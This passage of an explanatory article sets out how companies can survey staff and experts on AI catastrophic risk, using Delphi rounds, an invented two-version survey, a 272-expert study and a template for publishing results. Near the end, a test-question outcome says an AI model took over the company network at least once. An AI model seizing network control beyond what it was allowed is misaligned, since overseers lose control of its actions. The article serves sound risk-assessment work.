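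Discussion can also produce agreement that makes the estimate worse. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed social psychology research and concluded that pressure towards consensus persists even in Delphi and can reduce accuracy when a minority is right. Suppose that 15 of 20 engineers put a risk at 2% and the other five put it at 30% because they have seen a worrying test result. The average is 9%. If the five see only that most people disagree and lower their estimates to 10%, the average falls to 4%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. If they explain the test result, the other 15 have a reason to raise their estimates. Bolger and Wright therefore recommend giving participants each other's reasons as feedback.

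The invented company follows this advice. The university team divides first-round respondents who had the same version into groups of about nine, since in the reef study groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people combined. Each person sees the group's reasons, without names or numbers. Reef participants also saw each other's numbers, and some said this helped them notice they had misread a question. To catch such mistakes without showing the majority view, the team restates each person's own answer both ways, for example "You put the chance that this will happen at 95% and the chance that it will not at 5%." The person then answers again and says whether any change came from a misreading, a new argument or something else.

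The second round is also the company's only follow-up. Nobody contacts an individual about an answer, and everyone gets the same request in the same words, whether they wrote 0% or 95%. If someone's reason suggests the definition is unclear, the team sends a clarification to all respondents.

The reef study took five weeks by email, which here would use up about a fifth of the six months that staff are forecasting. So the company allows one week for each round and a few days in between.

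### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest test of this approach on AI risk. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks, and 214 of them (79%) finished all three rounds. After each round, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons behind them. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

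The average estimated probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations added no new safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The answer format may explain part of that 5% floor. With five levels, the bias towards equal shares described earlier pulls each answer towards 20%. Someone who gives the equal split a weight of one quarter would report 5% for a catastrophe they consider impossible. More rounds can't remove this bias, because everyone sees the same five levels each time. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

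Even after three rounds, the experts differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe, though they mostly agreed about who was most vulnerable to AI risks. A company should not expect two rounds to make its staff agree on a probability.

### When the two versions disagree

In the invented survey, 144 of the 200 staff answer the first round, 72 on each version, and 126 of them also answer the second. The table shows how many people gave each answer. For version B, the team has subtracted each answer from 100%.

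| Chance that the event will happen | A, first answer | B, first answer | A, final answer | B, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1% to under 5% | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 5% to under 10% | 15 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 10% to under 20% | 17 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 20% to under 50% | 15 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| 50% or more | 7 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **72** | **72** | **63** | **63** |
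| **Share at 20% or more** | **31%** | **47%** | **32%** | **37%** |

The first answers give the fairest test of the wording because group members influence each other during the discussion, so their later answers aren't independent. The first-round gap is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 32. The wording probably mattered, but the company can't tell whether the effect was small or large.

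The second round shows why. Eight people with version B move from over 50% to under 20% and say they had misread the question, writing a low number without noticing the "not", despite the bold type. A ninth person's mistake had the opposite effect. They had written 90% to mean that the event was very likely, and the team recorded it as a 10% chance. Following up only on alarming answers would have missed this mistake. With all nine corrected, the first-round share for version B would have been 38%, and the remaining gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. Since at least one in eight people misread version B, the company should not use it again.

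The company also looks for signs of conformity. Apart from the misreadings, nine people cross the 20% line in the second round, five upwards and four downwards, so the discussion did not push everyone in one direction. Worried respondents were also no more likely than others to drop out. Of the 18 people who skipped the second round, seven (39%) had put the chance at 20% or more, the same share as among all first-round respondents.

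In the final answers, version A falls just short of the one-third line and version B just exceeds it. Under the company's rule, one version over the line is enough, so the company starts work on the safeguards. Without the rule, managers who wanted to avoid the work could have quoted version A, and nobody could have called it wrong. Because 74 of the 200 staff did not finish the survey, the share of all 200 who would put the chance at 20% or more could be anywhere from 22% to 59%.

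The test questions resolve at the end of February, after the decision. The median answers to the four questions were 30%, 60%, 70% and 20%, and the first three events happened. The Brier score is (0.7² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 4, or about 0.20, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Four questions are too few to justify correcting the main estimate, but the first result is a warning, because the model took over the network at least once and staff had thought that unlikely.

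### What to publish

The company can use the same template for every survey, which lets readers compare one with the next.

| Item | Entry for the invented survey |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The whole form, with both versions of the main question |
| Decision rule | A third of final answers at 20% or more, on either version; written before the first round |
| Response rate | 144 of 200 (72%) in the first round, 126 (63%) in both, and any reasons people gave for declining |
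| Experience | Hours of use last month, in bands |
| Full distribution | The table of first and final answers, with a final median of 10% on each version |
| "Don't know" answers | 11 of 126; without them, the combined share at 20% or more is still 34% |
| Revisions | Nine corrected misreadings; all other changes by direction and stated reason |
| Follow-up and removals | Same request to everyone; no forms removed |
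| Test questions | Wording, median answers, outcomes and a Brier score of 0.20 |
| Outcome of the main event | Blank until July 2027 |

Some companies will not want to publish an event definition that reveals a weakness in their systems. They can give the full form to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did when it shared its survey questions with METR, and publish a version that marks where words were removed. The distribution and the response rate would not help an attacker, so a company has little excuse for leaving them out.
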